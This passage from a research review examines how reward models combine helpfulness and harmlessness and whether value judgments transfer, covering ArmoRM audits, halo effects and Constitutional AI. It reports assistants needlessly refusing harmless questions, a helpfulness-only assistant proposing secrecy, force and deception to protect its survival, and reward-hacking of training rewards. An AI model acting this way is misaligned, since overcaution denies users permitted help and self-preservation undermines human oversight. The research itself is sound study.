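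The limit applies to the average cost, so many very safe responses can make up for a few dangerous ones. The paper starts with a limit on every response but relaxes it because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that each response meets it. Later methods try to tighten the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one such method, HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

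### Averaging the weights of two assistants

A developer who doesn't know in advance which trade-off users will want can train one specialist per value and mix them afterwards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, average the models' parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts:

θ_mixed = w × θ_1 + (1 − w) × θ_2

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces nonsense, but it works here because both specialists start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. Rame and colleagues' working condition is that, on every reward, the mixture scores at least as well as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. An even mixture of the two specialists in the table would need to score at least 6 on helpfulness and 5.5 on harmlessness.

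They compared the mixtures with assistants trained on weighted sums by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The weighted sums did better on news summaries (0.340 against 0.367), and the mixtures did better on summaries of Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). Two training runs therefore did about as well as one run per weighting. Lee and colleagues got a less favourable result for the mixtures on BeaverTails, where they measured the area that a front covers, so larger is better. The mixtures covered 8.79, while a single assistant trained across all weightings covered 10.59.

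Rame and colleagues also mixed chat assistants trained on different reward models that all judged whether an answer was adequate. Because these reward models judged the same value, any trade-off between them comes from other differences between the models. Such differences could also cause part of the trade-off between a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model.

### Making addition work like "and"

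In a plain sum, a very high score on one value makes up for a poor score on the other. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, avoid this by comparing each response with a reference that counts as good enough. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference in scores into the probability that the response beats the reference, written σ(r − r_ref). The assistant then trains on the sum of the logarithms:

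u = log σ(r_help − ref_help) + log σ(r_harm − ref_harm)

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so u is the log of the probability that the response is good enough on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This holds only if the two judgments are independent once the prompt and response are fixed.

In their example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each value, and another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Each response's raw scores add up to 4.39, so a plain sum ranks them equally. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response scores 1.8 times as high.

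Wang and colleagues found that the transformed rewards beat the best plain weighting they tried on HH-RLHF, however far training had moved the assistant from its starting point. But the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it probably shared any faults in the data. In separate runs on harmlessness alone, the transformation also made the assistant less likely to fall back on telling users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer, a habit Bai and colleagues noticed in 2022.

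Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, changed only the harmlessness reward, replacing r with ln(1 + r) when it was above zero and with 2r when it was below. This doubled the penalty for negative scores and made each further increase in a positive score count for less. Excluding ties, an AI judge preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on a plain sum of the rewards 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Training on the plain sum had therefore missed gains in harmlessness that were possible without losing helpfulness. At least some of the apparent conflict between the two values comes from how developers combine the scores.

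### Pooling labels without saying which value they reflect

These methods need a separate signal for each value. When developers pool comparisons without recording which value each was judged on, the reward model ranks responses by how often each would beat a random alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* identifies this as a voting rule called the Borda count.

Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary, and labelers compare three replies: detailed instructions, general facts about locks, and a refusal. 60% of the labels reflect helpfulness and rank the replies in that order, while 40% reflect harmlessness and rank them in reverse. The instructions beat each of the other replies 60% of the time, while the facts win an average of 50% of their comparisons and the refusal wins 40%. A reward model trained on all the labels therefore scores the instructions highest.

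The result depends only on the rankings, so it makes no difference how harmful the instructions are. If they were worth 10 points on helpfulness and −100 on harmlessness, their average value would be −34, but they would still come first.

The proof assumes that the text doesn't reveal which standard applies. In HH-RLHF the text usually does reveal it, which may be why Anthropic's large reward models handled mixed data well. Jailbreaks are probably harder to judge because they make a harmful request look like something else.

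The paper's remedy is to have the reward model predict a spread of scores for each response. A wide spread suggests that the hidden standards disagree. To check this on whole datasets, the paper computes

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within responses)

A low r² means something missing from the text accounts for much of the variation. The r² was 0.89 for helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two pooled. Ordinary disagreement between workers would also lower r², but it should do so in the separate datasets too.

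Developers can then be cautious by scoring each response at the 1st percentile of its predicted scores. In one version, this reduced the share of jailbreaks where the harmful reply scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness pairs stayed at 66.2%. The ordinary pooled model's figures were 25.1% and 68.2%, so the improvement over that model is smaller and comes with a two-point drop in accuracy.

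In a related test, *Safe RLHF* asked workers for one overall preference. In spot checks, researchers approved fewer than 80% of these labels, compared with at least 90% when workers judged each value separately. An assistant trained on the overall preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels.

### Yogurt, and how to tell a conflict from a defect

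The width of a front built from two reward models shows how much the reward models conflict, and the values themselves may conflict less. The best evidence on this comes from Lee and colleagues' check on their training method, MAESTRO. The method trains one assistant that reads the desired weighting in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, an adversary keeps shifting the weightings towards those on which the assistant currently does worst. Training on BeaverTails took 9 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of the GPU-hours used by the eleven separate runs.

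As a check, all the assistants' existing responses were scored again with reward models that none of the assistants had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but a rival method that trains assistants to hit target reward values dropped far behind. This suggests that the rival method had fitted the reward models used in training more than the values they were meant to measure.

The check also exposed a fault in the harmlessness reward model used for training on HH-RLHF. Assistants told to put most of the weight on harmlessness refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, and the held-out one gave them low scores. The harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front had appeared to give up helpfulness for harmlessness, but under the held-out models it got worse on both values.

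The fault is unsurprising because the reward model was a GPT-2 model trained on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. Tanwar and Atanasova's similar harmlessness-only models preferred the refusal on 94% of harmless prompts.

Lee and colleagues report no such problem on BeaverTails, because its prompts are harmful and refusing is the right response. They treat it as the cleaner comparison, and the trade-off there is better evidence of a real conflict, since the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful one. But their example from BeaverTails is the question "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" MAESTRO refuses to answer when all the weight is on harmlessness, but with equal weights it lists deer, ducks and other game and tells the user to check local laws and get a licence. Hunting deer is legal in many places, so this refusal looks closer to the yogurt case than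 to a refusal to explain bomb-making.

The agreement rate between the two training reward models can't be used to detect the difference, because it is 26% on both datasets, even though the disagreement over yogurt is a plain error by one model. Changing the reward model reveals more. But if two harmlessness models disagree, at least one is wrong, and someone still has to decide which one, which is easy for yogurt but harder for hunting.

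### Preference vectors

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, also combine values after training. For each value they train one assistant on the normal labels and another on the same labels reversed, and subtract the second set of parameters from the first. The difference is the preference vector φ, which they add to the base model:

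θ = θ_base + η_help × φ_help + η_harm × φ_harm

The η coefficients set the strength of each value and can be changed without further training. Liang and colleagues normally train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

Training on reversed labels changes a model in largely, but not exactly, the opposite direction from training on normal labels. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the changes from normal and reversed helpfulness labels had a cosine similarity of −0.71, where −1 would mean exact opposites. Using both changes was better than using only the one from normal labels, and raised the harmlessness score from 1.27 to 3.25.

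The comparison with other methods on the same model shows again how a reward model can overlook needless refusals. The scores come from *Safe RLHF*'s reward and cost models, and the last column is the share of ordinary factual questions that each assistant refused:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% |
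| Preference vectors (DPO) | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% |
| Preference vectors (reinforcement learning) | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% |

The last assistant scores best on both values, but it also refuses seven in ten harmless questions. A developer looking only at the two scores would choose it.

Liang and colleagues then added vectors for honesty, meaning willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge, and for emotionally supportive counselling. They scored a smaller Llama model on all four values each time, including those they hadn't yet added:

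| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Those two and counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| Those two and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

These results are more direct evidence about transfer than a front is, because they include scores on values the assistants hadn't yet been trained on. Training on helpfulness and harmlessness together raised the counselling score by 2.65 and the honesty score by 0.41. Adding counselling then lowered the honesty score below the base model's, while adding honesty raised helpfulness by 0.88 and lowered counselling by 0.68. Each value is scored by a different reward model with its own scale, so the sizes of these changes can't be compared across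 values. A fault like the one over yogurt could also explain any of them, and Liang and colleagues didn't rescore the four-value assistants with a second set of reward models.

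## Reward models that give each value its own score

Liang and colleagues needed a different reward model to measure each value. A single multi-attribute reward model can replace them all by giving a response separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, safety and other values in one pass. This should make transfer easy to study, because a researcher can check directly whether the helpfulness score predicts people's judgments of safety. But the scores tend to rise and fall together, and it is hard to tell why.

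### How ArmoRM works

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, ArmoRM, which is built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. ArmoRM learns from ratings instead of comparisons, which would treat a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 the same as a pair rated 2 and 3.

ArmoRM has 19 outputs, usually called heads, ten of which were trained on two datasets. One is HelpSteer (2023), about 37,000 conversations that human annotators rated from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The other is UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated responses on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and overall quality. Of the other nine heads, one scores safety and was trained on safe/unsafe labels from BeaverTails, five score aspects of computer code,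 and three score general quality.

Each head is a weighted sum of the model's internal state h at the end of the response:

r_i = w_i · h

Training finds the weights w_i that minimize the squared difference between r_i and the rating, skipping any attribute that nobody rated for that response. Wang, Xiong and colleagues took h from an existing reward model trained to give a single score, and kept h fixed during training.

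A second small network, the gate, reads only the prompt and assigns the heads weights g_i that add up to 1. The final score is

R = sum of g_i × r_i

Suppose a refusal gets 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, while a full answer gets 0.3 and 0.8. If the gate gives safety a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3 on a risky prompt, the refusal scores higher, 0.69 to 0.45. If it uses weights of 0.1 and 0.9 on an ordinary prompt, the answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.27. The gate thus builds in the approach that Bai and colleagues suspected their large reward models were using, which is to classify the prompt first and then score the response.

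On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the single-score model whose internal states it uses. Most of the gain came from reasoning and harder chat questions, and safety rose from 87.8% to 92.2%. *reward-lens* (2026) examined how the preference between two responses builds up through a model's layers. The preference reached half its final size earlier in ArmoRM than in Skywork, a single-score reward model, and the depth at which it did so varied much more from pair to pair in ArmoRM. The paper attributes this to the gate, although the two models also differ in their training data.

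Each of ArmoRM's training responses has ratings from only one dataset, so none has both a helpfulness rating and a safety rating. Any agreement between its helpfulness and safety heads therefore has to come from the internal states they share, not from people who judged both.

### Why attribute ratings move together

Where annotators did rate several attributes of the same response, some of the ratings are nearly interchangeable. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes a follow-up dataset, gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in both:

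| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.94 could reflect a real link between the two values, since wrong answers are seldom helpful. It could also reflect general quality, because a capable model tends to write responses that are better in every respect. Or it could be a halo effect, in which the rater's overall impression influences every score.

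The correlation alone can't separate general quality from a halo. Suppose each rating is the sum of a shared part G and a part specific to the attribute, and that the specific parts are unrelated and equally variable. Then

correlation = variance of G / (variance of G + variance of the specific part)

To reach 0.94, G has to vary about 16 times as much as the specific part. The formula is the same whether G is the real quality of the response or the rater's mood.

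If G is real quality, a reward model trained on correctness has also learned something true about helpfulness. If G is a halo, the model will still predict helpfulness ratings well, because the same overall impression biased both sets of labels, but it may be poor at judging whether a response actually helps.

The coherence figures show that the choice of responses matters too. Stronger models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses, and nearly all were coherent (averaging 3.64 out of 4, up from 3.30), so differences in coherence could explain less of the variation in helpfulness.

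The low figures for complexity and verbosity show that raters weren't just repeating one number, but they are weaker evidence against a halo effect than they seem. "Verbose" isn't praise, so a rater who likes a response has no particular reason to call it verbose.

Reward models add shared influences of their own. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Any of these could push several attribute scores in the same direction. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's heads correlated strongly with its verbosity head, even though verbosity and helpfulness are only weakly related in HelpSteer's human ratings. They corrected for this before applying the gate:

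adjusted r_i = r_i − c_i × r_verbosity

with each c_i chosen so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. This presumably also removes some legitimate credit for longer answers where the extra length is useful.

### Measuring the halo

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo effects in 12 AI judges that scored 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on five criteria. The method predicts each score from estimates of the essay's quality, the judge's harshness and the criterion's difficulty, then checks whether a judge's errors on different criteria are correlated. For example, if a judge scores both an essay's grammar and its argument higher than predicted, that counts as halo. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

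Whether this is worse than human raters is unclear. Sunkavalli first compared the judges with trained raters who had scored two sets of English essays, and the raters' halo was near zero on one set and 0.26 on the other. When the AI judges scored those same English essays on the same criteria, the comparison reversed:

| English essays | AI judges (median) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
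| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The raters' halo went up even though the human scores hadn't changed, because the second analysis estimated essay quality from the human and AI scores together, which changed the errors. Sunkavalli treats the question as open. A measure that changes this much with the method can't be used to compare studies.

In a simpler and more convincing experiment, six of the cheaper judges scored the same essays again, one criterion per call instead of all five at once. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six. The essays and judges were the same, so any real links between the criteria were still there. About half of the measured halo therefore came from scoring the criteria together. The remaining 0.16 could be either halo or a real connection. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its AI judges score one criterion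 at a time by default, partly to avoid this problem.

Essay scoring differs from rating chat responses, but anyone collecting AI ratings for a multi-attribute reward model could make the same change. It would require more model calls.

### An audit of the 19 heads

In May 2026 an independent audit tested whether ArmoRM's heads measure what they are named for. It first used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to test what information they hold. One probe per head predicted whether a response scored above or below that head's median. All 19 probes did far better than guessing, with accuracies from 73.8% to 92.3%.

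The audit then took 800 pairs from HH-RLHF and checked whether each head gave the human-preferred response the higher score. Only one head, labeled readability, passed the audit's threshold of 65%. The helpfulness head picked the preferred response 42.9% of the time. (A few others, including honesty at 56.8%, missed the threshold but were still clearly above chance.)

These results are compatible because the test checked whether probes could predict the heads' scores, not whether those scores matched human judgments. A head's score is a weighted sum of the final activations, so a probe with access to all of them could recover it almost perfectly even if the weights were random. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't show that a head measures the value it is named after. The probes probably fell short of 100% because the audit first compressed 4,096 activations into 50 numbers.

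The choice of pairs may explain much of the poor agreement with people. The audit used the first 800 pairs in the dataset, not a random sample, and describes them as a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness. But the harmlessness files seem to load first by default, so all 800 may be harmlessness pairs. If so, the helpfulness head's 42.9% agreement would be a mild case of the familiar below-chance transfer from helpfulness to harmlessness.

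Noisy labels also limit how well any head could perform. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF still preferred the rejected response in 26% of the pairs. When GPT-4 judged the same pairs, it agreed with the human label on 86% of those where the reward model matched the label both before and after training on the dataset, but on only 34% of those where the reward model missed it both times. This suggests that many of the "errors" were questionable labels.

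On other data the heads did much better. The audit found that 17 of the 19 passed on RewardBench. It also built pairs from HelpSteer2 in which the human ratings differed by at least 2 points on one attribute and at most 1 on the others:

| Head | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, ordinary pairs | HelpSteer2, one attribute varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
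| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The verbosity and complexity heads clearly track their attributes, though the complexity figure is based on 35 pairs. Isolating helpfulness or correctness barely helped. People rate the two so similarly that few pairs separate them, and some of those may be rating mistakes.

A more serious problem is that the audit's labels include engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, none of which is among the 19 attributes that Wang, Xiong and colleagues list. Some heads therefore almost certainly have the wrong names. The five names in the table are probably right, because they match ArmoRM attributes and two of the heads behave as expected from their names. But the audit's result that safety, honesty, truthfulness and harmlessness form one tight cluster, with correlations of 0.83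 to 0.86, shouldn't count as evidence about those values.

The heads overlap heavily, and this finding doesn't depend on their names. Of the 171 possible pairs of heads, 25 had scores with correlations above 0.7. The heads' weights point in nearly unrelated directions, and similarity between weights explained only 28% of the variation in how strongly the scores correlated. Heads with quite different weights can still give correlated scores if the activations they take as input vary mostly in a few directions. This fits ArmoRM's construction, in which every head takes as input the internal states of a model trained to give one overall score.

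### Probing for six attributes

A probe is more informative when it predicts human ratings instead of the model's own scores. In *Probing Preference Representations* (November 2025), Huo, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called MRMBench on this idea. It covers harmlessness, using labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the five HelpSteer attributes. For each attribute, they froze the reward model, trained a linear classifier on its final activations, and tested the classifier on about 1,000 new responses. The easy version has two labels, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds a third in between.

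The best model, the 8-billion-parameter reward model GPM-LLaMA, averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. No model ranked near the top on all six attributes. The models differed most on harmlessness, with easy scores from 54.5% to 90.9%, while helpfulness scores ranged only from about 60% to 75%.

The averages make the models look somewhat better than they are. Nine of the eleven public reward models in the main results scored between 90.7% and 91.1% on complexity. Such different models would be unlikely to agree so closely unless most of their classifiers were giving the more common answer nearly every time. Two of the eleven also tied at exactly 54.5% on harmlessness, probably for the same reason. One was UltraRM, which comes from the same team as UltraFeedback, a dataset with no harmlessness ratings. Learning about helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness seems to have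 left little in UltraRM's activations that a linear probe could use to recognise harm.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train an assistant. For every attribute, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the assistant's responses beat those of the starting model. The reward models differed in size and in how much preference data they were trained on, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. More data would improve most attributes at once, so these correlations don't show that a reward model's representation of harm in particular makes an assistant harmless.

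A probe may predict an attribute well from information in a reward model that doesn't affect the model's score. The probe learns its own weights for each attribute, and the reward model's final layer may use quite different ones.

### Uneven accuracy within harmlessness

Giving harmlessness a single score assumes that it is a single quality. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RMB* with over 18,000 pairs of responses covering 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 kinds of harm. The prompts came from real users, 14 models wrote the responses, and GPT-4 scored them. In a sample of 200 pairs, people agreed with GPT-4's choice about three-quarters of the time.

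The top reward models' accuracy was fairly steady across helpfulness tasks but varied across kinds of harm. They did well on nonviolent crime and specialised advice, but all were weak on privacy and intellectual property. On sex-related prompts, some exceeded 70% while others fell below chance. Judgments about one kind of harm can therefore fail to carry over to another, even though both are classed as harmlessness. Some of the reward models were chat models whose safety rules sometimes led them to give neutral verdicts on harmful material, so part of the variation may come from those rules rather than an inability to judge harm.

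On RMB, ArmoRM picked the better response in 78.7% of the helpfulness pairs and 66.3% of the harmlessness pairs. The harmlessness score is far below its 92.2% for safety on RewardBench. RMB is harder partly because some of its pairs contain two harmless responses, one of which handles the request better, and a preference for refusals doesn't help a model choose between them.

Zhou and colleagues also ranked the top ten models on each value and found a correlation of −0.57 between the rankings, which they interpret as a trade-off. Selecting only the top ten could produce a negative correlation by itself, since a model that is mediocre on one value has to be strong on the other to make the list. Across all 19 models in their results, accuracy on helpfulness pairs has a correlation of about +0.7 with accuracy on harmlessness pairs.

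### The Deep Value Benchmark

When a value and a surface feature always occur together, training data can't show which one people care about. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) created this situation on purpose in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed chat models a series of choices by one user, who might, for example, always prefer an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that is fair and uses informal language. Then they swapped the styles and asked the models to predict whether the user would pick the option that avoids harm in informal language or the one that is fair in formal language.

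Across nine models, predictions followed the value 30% of the time and the style 70% of the time. Every model followed the value less than half the time, and larger models generally did slightly worse. Giving 40 examples instead of 5 made no difference, which is unsurprising because every example fits both explanations equally well.

For the same reason, following the style isn't exactly a mistake. The user might really care about formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore ran a version that told the models to go by the underlying value, but the rate rose only to 33%. The models matched options to values accurately when told which values were at stake, so the hard part seems to be working out which value explains a series of choices. People predicted 91% of choices correctly, but only after learning which value the user preferred. Nobody tested people on inferring that value from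 the user's choices, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 30%.

The benchmark tests nine chat models, the newest from April 2025, that learn from examples in a prompt. It doesn't test reward models, whose training data seldom ties a value to a feature as completely as these examples do. But HH-RLHF comes close to tying harmlessness to not answering, which may be why Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models preferred refusals even when the request was harmless.

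## Reward models trained from specific and general written principles

A single preference label can fit several values equally well, as can a series of choices like those in the Deep Value Benchmark. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2 in which the user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both responses politely ask what this means. The annotator preferred the longer response, which quotes the nonsense words, and gave tone as the reason in a written explanation. The other response seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase in English. Without that explanation, the annotator would seem to have preferred the longer response for its detail.

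Developers can remove some of this guesswork by stating the value in words and having an AI use that statement to choose between responses. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as Constitutional AI, named for its list of principles, the constitution. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used it for an early direct test of whether judgments about some traits extend to others.

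### How a principle becomes a score

Kundu and colleagues wanted to discourage statements in which an assistant seems to want things for itself. They chose five traits to target: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on a self-identity. When they asked an assistant trained only for helpfulness how it would protect something essential to its survival, it listed secrecy, force and deception. The traits describe what the models write, and the researchers don't assume that the models want anything.

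For each trait, a language model wrote nearly 20,000 questions, such as whether it is wrong to turn an AI off without its approval. An assistant with 6.4 billion parameters gave two responses to each question. The labelling AI was a language model with 175 billion parameters that had not been trained as an assistant. It received the question, both responses and a principle drawn at random from the four for that trait, and had to answer (A) or (B). Under one of the power principles, it had to pick the response that showed "less of a desire for power and control".

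Kundu and colleagues recorded how probable each answer was, not just which one was more likely. If the labelling AI gave (A) a probability of a and (B) a probability of b, the label was

p = a / (a + b)

and the reward model learned by minimising

loss = −p × log q − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

where q is the Bradley–Terry probability that response A beats response B. The loss is lowest when q equals p. With a = 0.48 and b = 0.12, p is 0.8, and the best difference between the two scores is about 1.39. A plain label of "A is better" would have kept pushing the scores apart, so doubtful judgments have less influence under this method.

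### Five trained traits and fourteen others

The resulting reward model, also with 175 billion parameters, was tested on nine sets of questions related to the five traits. The sets cover desires for power, self-replication, survival and not being shut down, risk-seeking, discomfort with a lack of power, self-identity, and desires to preserve and to increase one's options. Most questions give a statement and ask whether the assistant would say it, with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers. The reward model gets a question right if it scores the harmless answer higher. Guessing gets 50% right, or 45% on the survival set, where some questions have more than two answers.

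The trait-trained model clearly outperformed two Anthropic reward models of the same size, one trained on helpfulness comparisons and the other on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Statements about survival were the easiest to judge. The test answers look quite different from the conversational responses used in training, so the model had learned more than the style of those responses.

Kundu and colleagues then tested 14 traits they hadn't trained on, including Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy, neuroticism, a desire for wealth and the belief that ends justify means. They report reasonable success on all 14, again compared with the two older reward models.

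Some of these traits are fairly close to the training principles. Wanting wealth or resources is close to wanting power. One power principle favours humility, which bears directly on narcissism. One self-preservation principle favours "flexibility and corrigibility" (accepting correction), which is related to a new test about refusing to change goals. Psychopathy is further from the principles, so success there is better evidence of transfer. Still, a reward model could pass most of these tests by learning to mark down any AI that describes itself as selfish or ambitious. That would be useful, but it is one broad judgment applied 14 times, and it might not help with a value such as fairness.

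The results were less favourable on ordinary harmlessness, which was tested on 500 pairs of responses where four crowdworkers had independently agreed about which was less harmful. As the trait-trained reward models got larger and better at recognising the traits, their accuracy on these pairs fell. The largest still did better than the helpfulness-only model, so transfer to harmlessness was positive by that comparison. On a separate set of 438 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the largest trait-trained model did notably worse than the model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

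Reward models trained on responses from the 6.4-billion-parameter assistant consistently beat those trained on responses from larger assistants. Kundu and colleagues suggest that two responses from a small assistant are more likely to differ in meaning, while two from a large one may differ mainly in wording. The labelling AI would then be judging the wording, and the reward model would learn patterns that have little to do with the trait. This explanation is tentative, and making the largest assistant's responses more random didn't help.

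### "Do what's best for humanity"

Writing questions and principles for every unwanted trait is laborious, and nobody can list all such traits. Kundu and colleagues therefore tried replacing the specific principles with a general one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They used nine differently worded principles, again drawn at random. One is to choose the response that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. Three of the nine mention the AI's own interests or desires, so the general principles do indirectly refer to the traits they are meant to cover.

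They trained two versions of this reward model:

| Reward model | Questions and responses | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Trait-trained | About the five traits | Specific to each trait |
| Controlled humanity model | The same as above | Best for humanity |
| General humanity model | About a wider range of traits | Best for humanity |

Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the principles, because the questions, responses and labelling AI are identical. The general model's 97,706 questions weren't chosen independently of the traits either, because they covered the five original traits and others that a language model had suggested.

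Both humanity models did reasonably well on the nine test sets, and on some traits they nearly matched the trait-trained model. They did worst on self-identity, where they preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that an AI's insistence on its own identity has little obvious connection with what is good for humanity.

The standard for self-identity was also muddled. One of the specific principles favours "greater belief in the continuity of identity", and another favours responses that avoid implying a persistent identity. A third asks which response fits the views of Derek Parfit, a philosopher who argued that personal identity matters less than people think. A labelling AI that knows only about the good of humanity could hardly be expected to arrive at this combination. (The humanity models also struggled with neuroticism, another trait that seems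 to have little to do with humanity's interests.)

On the crowdsourced harmlessness pairs, however, both humanity models beat the trait-trained one. The controlled version differs from the trait-trained model only in its principles, so its advantage must come from their general wording. Training on a wider range of questions helped further. At 175 billion parameters, the general model beat the reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, although none of the general model's training questions came from attempts to provoke conventional harm.

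That last comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the human-trained model had to learn two conflicting values at once, which had made Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models less accurate on harmlessness. Comparing the humanity model with a harmlessness-only model would have been a harder test, and would have better shown how much a general principle can replace direct training.

The controlled model's harmlessness accuracy changed with model size in much the same way as the trait-trained model's. Kundu and colleagues attribute this to the questions and responses the two models shared. If they are right, the trait-trained model's accuracy fell mostly because it was trained on a narrow set of questions about AI, and different principles alone wouldn't have prevented the drop.

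### The jump between 52 and 175 billion parameters

Kundu and colleagues trained reward models with 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters on the same labels, and most of the improvement in recognising the traits came between the two largest sizes. The 52-billion-parameter model trained on the traits recognised survival, power and risk-seeking fairly well but did worse on the other traits. The humanity principles seemed to work only at 175 billion parameters, although smaller models trained on them were good at judging ordinary harmlessness.

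The paper compares this to a phase transition, but it tested no models between 52 and 175 billion parameters, so the improvement could equally have been gradual across that range. The jump also depended on the training responses. Reward models trained on responses from the largest assistant never performed very well, so they showed no significant jump.

Current models may not need to be this large, because they do far more with the same number of parameters than models from 2023. The jump is evidence that good labels weren't enough without a capable reward model. All five reward models learned from labels by the same 175-billion-parameter AI, but the smaller ones still couldn't apply its judgments to the test questions.

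### Transfer, or a labelling AI applying what it knows?

Suppose the labelling AI must pick which response to a question about seizing power is better for humanity. If it picks the one that declines power, it has already inferred, before any reward training, that power-seeking is bad for humanity, and the reward model is trained on that conclusion as a label. When the controlled humanity model later gives lower scores to statements about power, it is repeating a judgment about power from its training labels, not deriving one from the general value.

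The same explanation doesn't account for the trait-trained model's success on psychopathy or the general humanity model's success on conventional harm. The labelling AI never judged pairs written to test for either, so each reward model must have generalized to new material. But reward models are built from pretrained language models, which have presumably learned from ordinary text that desire for power, manipulation and cruelty often go together. Training on five traits may only have linked low scores to a concept of bad character learned in pretraining.

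Other work supports the view that pretrained models start out with considerable moral knowledge. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) elicited moral judgments from pretrained models without human labels by searching for mutually consistent answers. Models trained on these answers did at least as well as those trained on human labels. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) gave AI judges written criteria with no extra training, and they often matched or beat fully trained reward models. The criteria raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's score on RewardBench 2 by 6.54 points, but they made little difference on some safety tests, perhaps because the judges were already applying similar standards.

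*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that judge models barely improved when they used principles they had written themselves. Filtered principles helped more, but the filter kept those that led to scores matching the correct answers, so some of the gain came from using those answers.

One way to separate the two explanations would be to have the labelling AI judge the test pairs directly, using the humanity principles. If it did no better than the reward model on the 14 new traits, reward training would have passed on nearly all of its ability to judge them. If it did much better, the difference would show how much of that ability was lost. Training a reward model on human labels for power alone, then testing it on psychopathy, would remove the labelling AI from the experiment.

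A developer can rely on a model's existing knowledge of a value if ordinary text covers that value well, but this leaves the interpretation to the model. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem with the humanity principle, because the meaning an AI gives it will depend on the culture, language and period of its training text.

### What happened when assistants trained on the scores

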